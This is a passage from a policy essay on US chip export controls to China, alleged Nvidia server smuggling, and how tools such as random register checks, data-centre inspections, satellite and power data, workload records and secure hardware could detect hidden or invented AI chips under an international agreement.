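On the day the Justice Department announced the guilty pleas in Texas, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell in China. The Commerce Department put the change into effect in January 2026 and began considering applications individually instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for use in the United States, and a laboratory there had to test the chips, according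 to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

McGuire had warned that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Sales fell far short of that number, largely because Beijing restricted imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

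When China refused the weaker H20, McGuire thought it was almost certainly bargaining for better chips, but it then kept most of the better chips out too. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong represented about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch expects from Huawei in all of 2026. Beijing was giving up so much computing power that it seems at least as likely to have been protecting Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from competition as holding out for Blackwell chips. Refusing foreign chips can therefore make a country appear to have plenty of its own, even if its government only wants to support domestic chipmakers.

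On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter but left further sales out of its forecast. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

The day before, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had released a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions by remotely renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company based in China, or in one of about 20 other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. All the training runs that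 Unemployment Labs identified would probably exceed it, since the smallest used an estimated 500 to 600 Blackwell chips, each more than twice as powerful as an H100.

The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sellers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. China's commerce ministry objected that the rule disrupts normal trade and global supply chains.

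### Whether the high estimates changed policy

McGuire writes that concern about Huawei as a competitor was one cause of the H200 decision. The Wire China says that Nvidia's pitch about Huawei worked, together with the personal diplomacy of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. Neither source attributes the decision to Nvidia's figure of 1 million chips or to any other estimate.

Trump may have had several other reasons. He announced the change after a summit with Xi, and Huang had lobbied for it for months. The government would also collect a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, said that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. His own department had given Congress the estimate of 200,000, so the government already had evidence against the high estimates.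 Those estimates may have persuaded officials, or may only have helped them justify a decision they wanted to make for other reasons.

Later policy did not follow the estimates of Huawei's output. In September 2026, Epoch published a figure for 2025 that was four times the Commerce Department's. Two months later, Washington tightened its controls instead of relaxing them further, which suggests that high estimates alone do not lead to looser controls. Its stated reason was that Chinese companies were getting access to American chips by other routes.

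The government has still not publicly settled how many of those chips are in China. According to Tao, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that Washington would tighten the controls again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached the country. Kratsios had already cited intelligence that Moonshot used banned chips, but Moonshot could have used them in a data centre abroad.

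## What proposed AI verification tools would reveal about invented and hidden chips

An agreement could let inspectors count the chips in a country, so governments would no longer have to rely on estimates like those of Huawei's output. Researchers have proposed many tools for this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assesses which ones are ready to use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for combinations that would still work if one tool failed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines chips that can report on themselves.

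These proposals, like the MIRI draft treaty, are mainly meant to catch a state that secretly exceeds the limits. Scher and colleagues rate eleven tools by how well each would help locate chip clusters of different sizes, but not by how well each would test whether declared chips exist. Many of the tools would do both, though rarely equally well.

### Sampling a chip register

Inspectors could test the chip register that the MIRI draft requires by choosing entries at random and going to look for the chips. If a share q of the entries is phantom, each check has a 1 − q chance of landing on a real chip. The chance that k checks find at least one phantom is therefore

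1 − (1 − q)^k.

In the payment example, a state with 60,000 chips declared 100,000, so 40 per cent of the chips on its register were invented. Ten random checks would find at least one invented chip 99.4 per cent of the time. Detecting a smaller overstatement as reliably would take more checks.

| Share of the register that is phantom | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
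| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the length of the register. If 1 per cent of the entries are phantom, 299 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million. At half an hour per check, four inspectors would need about five working days.

Finding one phantom chip proves that the register is wrong, but a payer also wants to know how many there are. If inspectors checked for 300 chips and could not find 120 of them, they would estimate that 40 per cent of the register was phantom, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. On a register of 100,000 chips, that is between 34,500 and 45,500 phantoms. At $3,000 a chip each year, the difference between those two figures is worth $33 million a year to the payer.

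These checks cannot find a chip that is not on the register, however many are run. Missing 1,000 hidden chips would also be more serious than missing 1,000 invented ones, which would cost the payer $3 million a year. Based on figures from Scher and colleagues, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit in their draft, in about twelve days.

### Fake servers with real labels

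A serial number proves little if someone can move it to another machine. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Liaw had pleaded not guilty.

According to the indictment, the group kept non-working copies of the servers in the company's warehouses after the real ones had gone to China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) says that, to prepare for a US Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, one of the accused and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and reattach them, then packed the copies in the manufacturer's boxes. Fortune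 (2026) says that the group had already used the same copies to get through a company inspection. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* also covers relabelled goods.

If the allegations are true, the copies were phantom servers meant to hide the removal of the real ones. Inspectors who compared the stickers with a register would have found nothing wrong, but an inspector who tried to switch on a copy would have discovered that it was fake and that a real server was missing. An existence check can therefore expose concealment when a state has listed its chips and then moved them, although it does not show where they went.

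A better test would be to read the identity number stored inside the chip and time the chip on a set calculation. The quality of the test matters as much as the number of checks. If 1 per cent of the chips on the register are phantoms and inspectors recognise only half of the phantoms they examine, they need 598 checks instead of 299. If they recognise none, more checks will not help.

### Inspecting declared data centres

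Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start work immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Most of the other tools they examined would need years of research first. Without the cameras, a state could move the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors, as the salad oil company did with its oil. Counting at every site on the same day would also prevent this, but would take more inspectors.

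A full count of the chips in a declared building is a very good test for invented chips. It can also find hidden chips there if inspectors check every rack and compare the total with the register, but it gives no information about other buildings.

States will want to keep inspectors out of some declared sites too. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could have less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as military ones, and rely more on automated monitoring. This would make a military data centre the best place to list chips that do not exist. A payer could refuse to pay for any chip that inspectors cannot examine, but a state with real chips at such a site would then get nothing for limiting them.

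### Production and sales records

Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and compare them with each state's register of declared chips. A chip that appears in the sales records but not on the register may be hidden, while a chip on the register that no company has any record of making is probably invented.

If a state both hides and invents chips, the two lies can cancel out in the total. Suppose companies have sold 60,000 chips to a country. If the state hides 10,000 of them and invents another 10,000, it declares 60,000 and the totals agree. Inspectors would therefore have to match individual serial numbers, not just totals, and then look for the chips. A careful state could give its invented chips the serial numbers of the hidden ones, as prosecutors say the Supermicro group did, so inspectors would need to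 test the chips physically even if every number matched.

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, like the gap in Iraq's bomb records, because owners resell chips, scrap them and move them abroad. The records also leave out smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. They consider future production easier to track because TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors and only two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Under their draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This would cut off the supply of new hidden chips but would not reveal those already sold.

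### Satellite images and electricity

An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 need about 7 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to detect sites of that size from their buildings, substations and heat. They would also send inspectors to other sites that use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. They are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a site with 1,000 chips, and think finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

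Power data can also expose invented chips. A state that declares 100,000 H100s at one site would need 70 megawatts to run them. If the site can draw only 40, at least 42,000 of the chips are switched off or do not exist.

A state could fool satellites and power meters by installing a large enough power connection and running heaters. Imitating 40,000 H100s would take 28 megawatts, which would cost about $12 million a year at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. The state would be paid $120 million for the invented chips. Satellites and power meters are therefore much better at finding large hidden sites than at proving that a site is full of chips.

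### Workload records

A data centre can record what each chip does and when. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator lists all its jobs, inspectors verify the list, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could check a sample of the jobs by rerunning them on computers that both sides trust.

The accounts would have to be very precise. By the figures in the MIRI draft, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A state with 60,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The run would use 0.65 per cent of those, or 0.05 per cent of a year's chip-hours if the state spread it over a year. A forbidden run is therefore easier to hide in a larger declared programme.

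An operator could also free up chip time by claiming that permitted jobs took longer than they did, much as a state can hide bombs by exaggerating how many it has used. To catch this, inspectors need to know how long each job should take on a given set of chips. Baker and colleagues list estimating this as an open research problem, along with detecting code designed to pass a partial re-run.

Phantom chips make such accounts harder for a state to keep, because they do no work. In the example, the state would have to explain an extra 28.8 million chip-hours a month for its 40,000 phantoms. It could declare those chips idle, but the MIRI draft would let inspectors continually verify that a chip is switched off, so the state would need something to show them. The accounts do not cover chips outside the declared data centres.

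### Hardware that reports its own use

Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips that could produce some of these records by logging the chips' activity. They also describe two kinds of external device that inspectors could add to existing chips. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure things like power use. Confidential software would then compare the results with what the operator had declared.

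Aarne and Petrie go further and propose a separate secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-detecting enclosure. The processor could make signed statements about what the chip had done and block uses that an agreement forbids. Scher and Thiergart describe how chips could also prove where they are by answering signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server.

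If the security holds, requiring each chip to sign with its own secret key, a long number stored inside it, is the best available test for phantom chips, since a chip that does not exist cannot sign anything. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, or keep it on the register after scrapping it. Extracting a key would be much harder than moving a sticker from one chip to another, but a government has more resources to attempt it than a smuggler does.

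A hidden chip would not respond. The secure processor could still make hiding less attractive if the chip stopped working without regular permission from the coalition. In the payment example, the owner would then lose the $5,000 a year that a hidden chip earned from forbidden use, and so would have no reason to hide it. This works only for chips that have the processor. Owners of older chips could refuse to install it, or to accept software updates that revealed a chip's location. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted servers, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, so people who use smuggled chips already have to manage without its help.

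States would also have to trust the factory that makes the secure processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Testing three in every thousand would raise the chance to 95 per cent. Rival blocs that could not agree on a design could each build one processor and require their outputs to match.

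None of these tools is ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected a version that could resist a capable state to take two to five more years. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that American lawmakers were still only proposing to require location tracking in advanced chips in 2026.

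### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection can reveal a whole hidden data centre, if inspectors know where to go. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it. Each state would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

Twenty inspections are unlikely to find a hidden cluster without good leads. If a country has 5,000 buildings that could hold one and inspectors pick 20 at random, they have a 0.4 per cent chance of choosing the right building. They would have to narrow the list to 500 buildings to reach the 4 per cent yearly chance that was enough to deter concealment in the payment example. Without an existence check, they would need a 10 per cent chance, which would mean narrowing the list to 200.

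The draft's most important weakness is that a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the coalition's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The state under inspection must also approve the inspectors.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation. After Iraq, this is attractive because the coalition could respond to a refusal without having to guess the reason for it.

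Challenge inspections would do little to expose phantom chips, because a state would list those at declared sites. If inspectors found cooling equipment and a heavy power connection but no chips in an undeclared building, they might not be able to tell whether the state had removed the chips before the inspection or had built an empty hall to attract a payment for access, as in the example based on Kumchang-ri.

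### Interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, since they need no new technology, but find their effectiveness hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The effectiveness of interviews is also uncertain, as people may be able to lie without inspectors noticing.

Many people have to know about a hidden data centre, including the technicians who run it and the companies that supply it, but a few officials can invent 10,000 chips on paper. If each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the deception in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent when 200 people know and 5 per cent when five know.

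Physical inspections force a liar to involve more people. Prosecutors say the Supermicro group needed a team to set up its fake servers and arranged the team's meals and van transport, according to an April 2026 article in Fortune. A state that must set up thousands of fake servers for inspectors therefore runs a greater risk of exposure than one that only has to submit a list.

The MIRI draft protects anyone who reports a false declaration, but people may still have less reason to report phantom chips than hidden ones. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because they fear what a secret AI project could do. Phantom chips endanger nobody directly, and an official who reports them may cost his own country money. A coalition could offer a reward, although Scher and colleagues warn that people may see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

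### How the tools compare

| Tool | Readiness | Phantom chips | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register with random checks | Usable now | Very good if inspectors test the chips, poor if they only read labels | Shows only that listed chips have gone missing |
| Inspection of declared data centres | Usable now | Very good | Finds extra chips only inside declared buildings |
| Production and sales records | Past records exist; factory monitoring does not | Good with serial numbers and physical checks | Suggests how many are missing but not where; misses smuggled chips |
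| Satellite images and power data | In use | Sets a maximum, which heaters can defeat | Good for sites with 10,000 chips or more |
| Workload records | Needs research | Exposes chips with no work to show | None outside declared sites |
| Hardware that reports its own use | Probably years away | Best, if keys stay secret | Cannot find chips but may be able to disable them |
| Challenge inspections | Usable once states agree | Little | Very good at the right site |
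| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Better for staged fakes than for false paperwork | Good when many people know |

The tools available to inspectors now are good enough to keep most invented chips off a register. Finding hidden chips is harder because it depends on leads, old records and people willing to talk. A coalition could therefore start by checking that declared chips exist, which would also lower the chance of detection it needs for hidden chips. But its rules against hiding could give states new reasons to exaggerate.

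### Penalties that punish only missing entries

An inaccurate register would breach the MIRI draft whether the number was too high or too low. But the responses that Scher and colleagues list, which include extra monitoring, sanctions and making the state give up AI hardware, suit a state that has too many chips. None recovers money from a state that has claimed too many. If a coalition added payments without changing these rules, a state unsure of its own total would declare the highest number it thought possible. Suppose it knows that it has between 59,000 and 61,000 chips. Leaving one out could cost it $50,000, while listing one that does not exist brings in $3,000.

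Fines for each phantom chip that inspectors find would have to be very large. If inspectors check 300 entries on a register of 100,000, each phantom has a 0.3 per cent chance of being checked, so the fine would have to be about $1 million per phantom found to cancel out a payment of $3,000.

The coalition could instead apply the sample's result to the whole register. If 40 per cent of the sampled chips do not exist, it pays for 60 per cent of the register. On average, the state then receives $3,000 for each real chip and nothing for invented ones, however many it adds. A sample of a few hundred chips would thus have almost the same effect on the state's incentives as a perfect existence check, and with a modest fine added, the state would lose money on average by exaggerating.

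Honest states with untidy records or bad luck bear the cost. Suppose that 1 per cent of a state's 60,000 entries are mistakes. A sample of 300 would usually include between zero and six of them, so the state could lose up to $3.6 million a year, when the right deduction is $1.8 million. A larger sample would reduce the error. The coalition could also let states mark a limited number of entries as doubtful, and wait for an inspection before paying for those entries or fining the state. The limit must be low, because otherwise a state could list hidden chips as doubtful and claim to have lost track of them.

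### Proofs that show only a maximum

To protect secrets, Scher and Thiergart suggest using zero-knowledge methods to check how states use their chips. These methods show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A data centre might use them to prove that it had trained nothing above the limit, but this is equally true of a data centre working just below the limit and of one with no chips. So a state could pass every such test while falsely claiming that the agreement was holding back a huge programme.

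A payer could also ask a state to prove that it has at least a certain number of chips. For example, inspectors could set a calculation that would take 100,000 chips one hour. A state with only 60,000 would need an hour and forty minutes. The inspectors would first have to cut the site off from outside networks so that chips elsewhere couldn't do part of the work.

The test uses computing time that would cost the state about $200,000 per test if an hour on one chip is worth $2. A larger problem is that the test reveals roughly how much computing power the state has, which the zero-knowledge proof was meant to keep secret. Paying states according to how much they use their chips would not avoid this problem, and would encourage them to run pointless calculations, just as refrigerant factories made extra waste gas.

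### When a certified count sets the payment

If the coalition bases payments on the same chip count it uses to enforce limits, it will also pay states for old and broken chips. Scher and colleagues suggest a programme for private owners that avoids part of this problem. Governments would buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. A coalition could do the same for states, but it would have to test which chips still worked.

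Paying in broad bands would also weaken the link between chip count and payment. Suppose a state with fewer than 50,000 chips gets nothing, and one with 50,000 to 99,999 gets $150 million a year. A state with 60,000 chips then gains nothing by inventing or buying another 30,000. But a state with 49,000 can gain $150 million a year by adding 1,000, which is $150,000 per added chip.

Bands would therefore remove the temptation to overstate for most states and greatly increase it for those just below a threshold. Inspectors could concentrate on registers just above a threshold. If 1,000 of 50,000 entries are phantom, 149 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Checks would not help if the state had bought 1,000 cheap chips, so the coalition would also need a rule about which chip models count.

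### Plans, people and methods

All of these tools work best on chips. Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of chips for several months. None of the proposals includes a way to measure how large a programme would have become without an agreement.

Production records could give some evidence about plans, because a state that intended to buy 100,000 chips would have to order them. It could cancel the orders once it had secured a payment, so a payer should give more weight to non-refundable deposits. That would make exaggeration expensive, but it would also push states with serious plans to commit to buying chips that the coalition would prefer they didn't buy.

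The MIRI draft proposes checking on people through interviews, monitoring of former AI researchers' jobs, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named on six well-known AI models, got 2,708, and used this to estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Such lists could help test a state's claim about its workforce, since a real frontier developer is likely to have left some trace in past work. They would become less useful once money depended on them, because adding a name to a paper is easy. They would also miss anyone who had always worked in secret.

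Secret methods are even harder to detect. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar techniques in the training runs they monitor, but a state would avoid using a secret method there. A single discovery can greatly reduce the computation needed for a given result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven.

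A false claim of a breakthrough would be easier to test. If a state said it could train a model with a tenth of the usual computation, inspectors could ask it to train a small one that way on chips they had checked, and compare the result with an ordinary model. The state could keep its code secret, but inspectors would then need to be sure it had not brought in a model it had already trained. The proposals do not include such a test, perhaps because they are not designed for a state that wants to look more advanced than it is.

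### Daley on assurance and espionage

Better tools might not make an agreement easier to reach. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that demands for assurance and fear of espionage reinforce each other. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. A state worries about what inspectors could learn from its data, so it restricts what they can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials who must approve the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks. These require more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

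Advances in AI could speed up this loop. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run in the data is also better at extracting secrets from that data. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing supply is. The inspected state also has to worry about what a rival could learn from the same data ten years later, with better software.

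Daley's historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for spying. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests. The case fits Daley's argument, which for AI is a forecast. It does not show that the loop caused the failure, because, as Daley acknowledges, the two sides also disagreed about other things.

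His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design inspection systems that separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state confirm what inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this to be possible against a hostile government. He also wants the two sides to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, and their work was later used in the 1996 test ban treaty, but it took them two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

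The MIRI draft does not meet this standard for most of its members. It requires the coalition's technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so a smaller state that opened its data centres to inspectors would also be opening them to those two countries.

### Whether a state with little to show fears inspection more

Daley writes about states that have valuable secrets. A state with a small AI programme has fewer bottlenecks and methods worth spying on, but if it has exaggerated the programme, an inspection threatens everything it gains from the exaggeration. Khrushchev feared that inspectors would see how weak he was, and British ministers had a similar worry in 1932.

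No study appears to test whether weak states resist inspection more than strong ones. In the payment example, the amount a state could lose from an inspection depends on the gap between the chips it has and the chips it claims. A state with 60,000 chips that declares 100,000 would lose $120 million a year if inspectors counted them, while one with 5,000 chips that made the same claim would lose $285 million. A state that accurately declared 5,000 chips would lose no money, but it might still prefer to avoid a count if a rival overestimated its programme and treated it more carefully as a result.

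Daley wants verification to be filterable, meaning that it separates the answer inspectors need from the secrets a state needs to protect. This would not reassure a state that has exaggerated its number of chips, because that number is both what inspectors need and what the state needs to hide. Such a state would gladly accept a system that reported only whether it was below the limit. An honest state with trade secrets would want that system too, so asking for it is not a sign of bluffing.

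A coalition could let each state choose between $3,000 a year for every chip that inspectors count and a flat $60 million a year for a check that reveals only whether the state is complying. A state with 60,000 real chips would earn $180 million a year by allowing the count, and would refuse only if it valued its secrecy at more than $120 million a year. A state with 5,000 chips would take the flat payment, since a count would bring it only $15 million. It could then keep its real number secret without inventing any chips. The coalition would pay that state $45 million a year more than under a count, and would have to set a minimum programme size for the flat payment.
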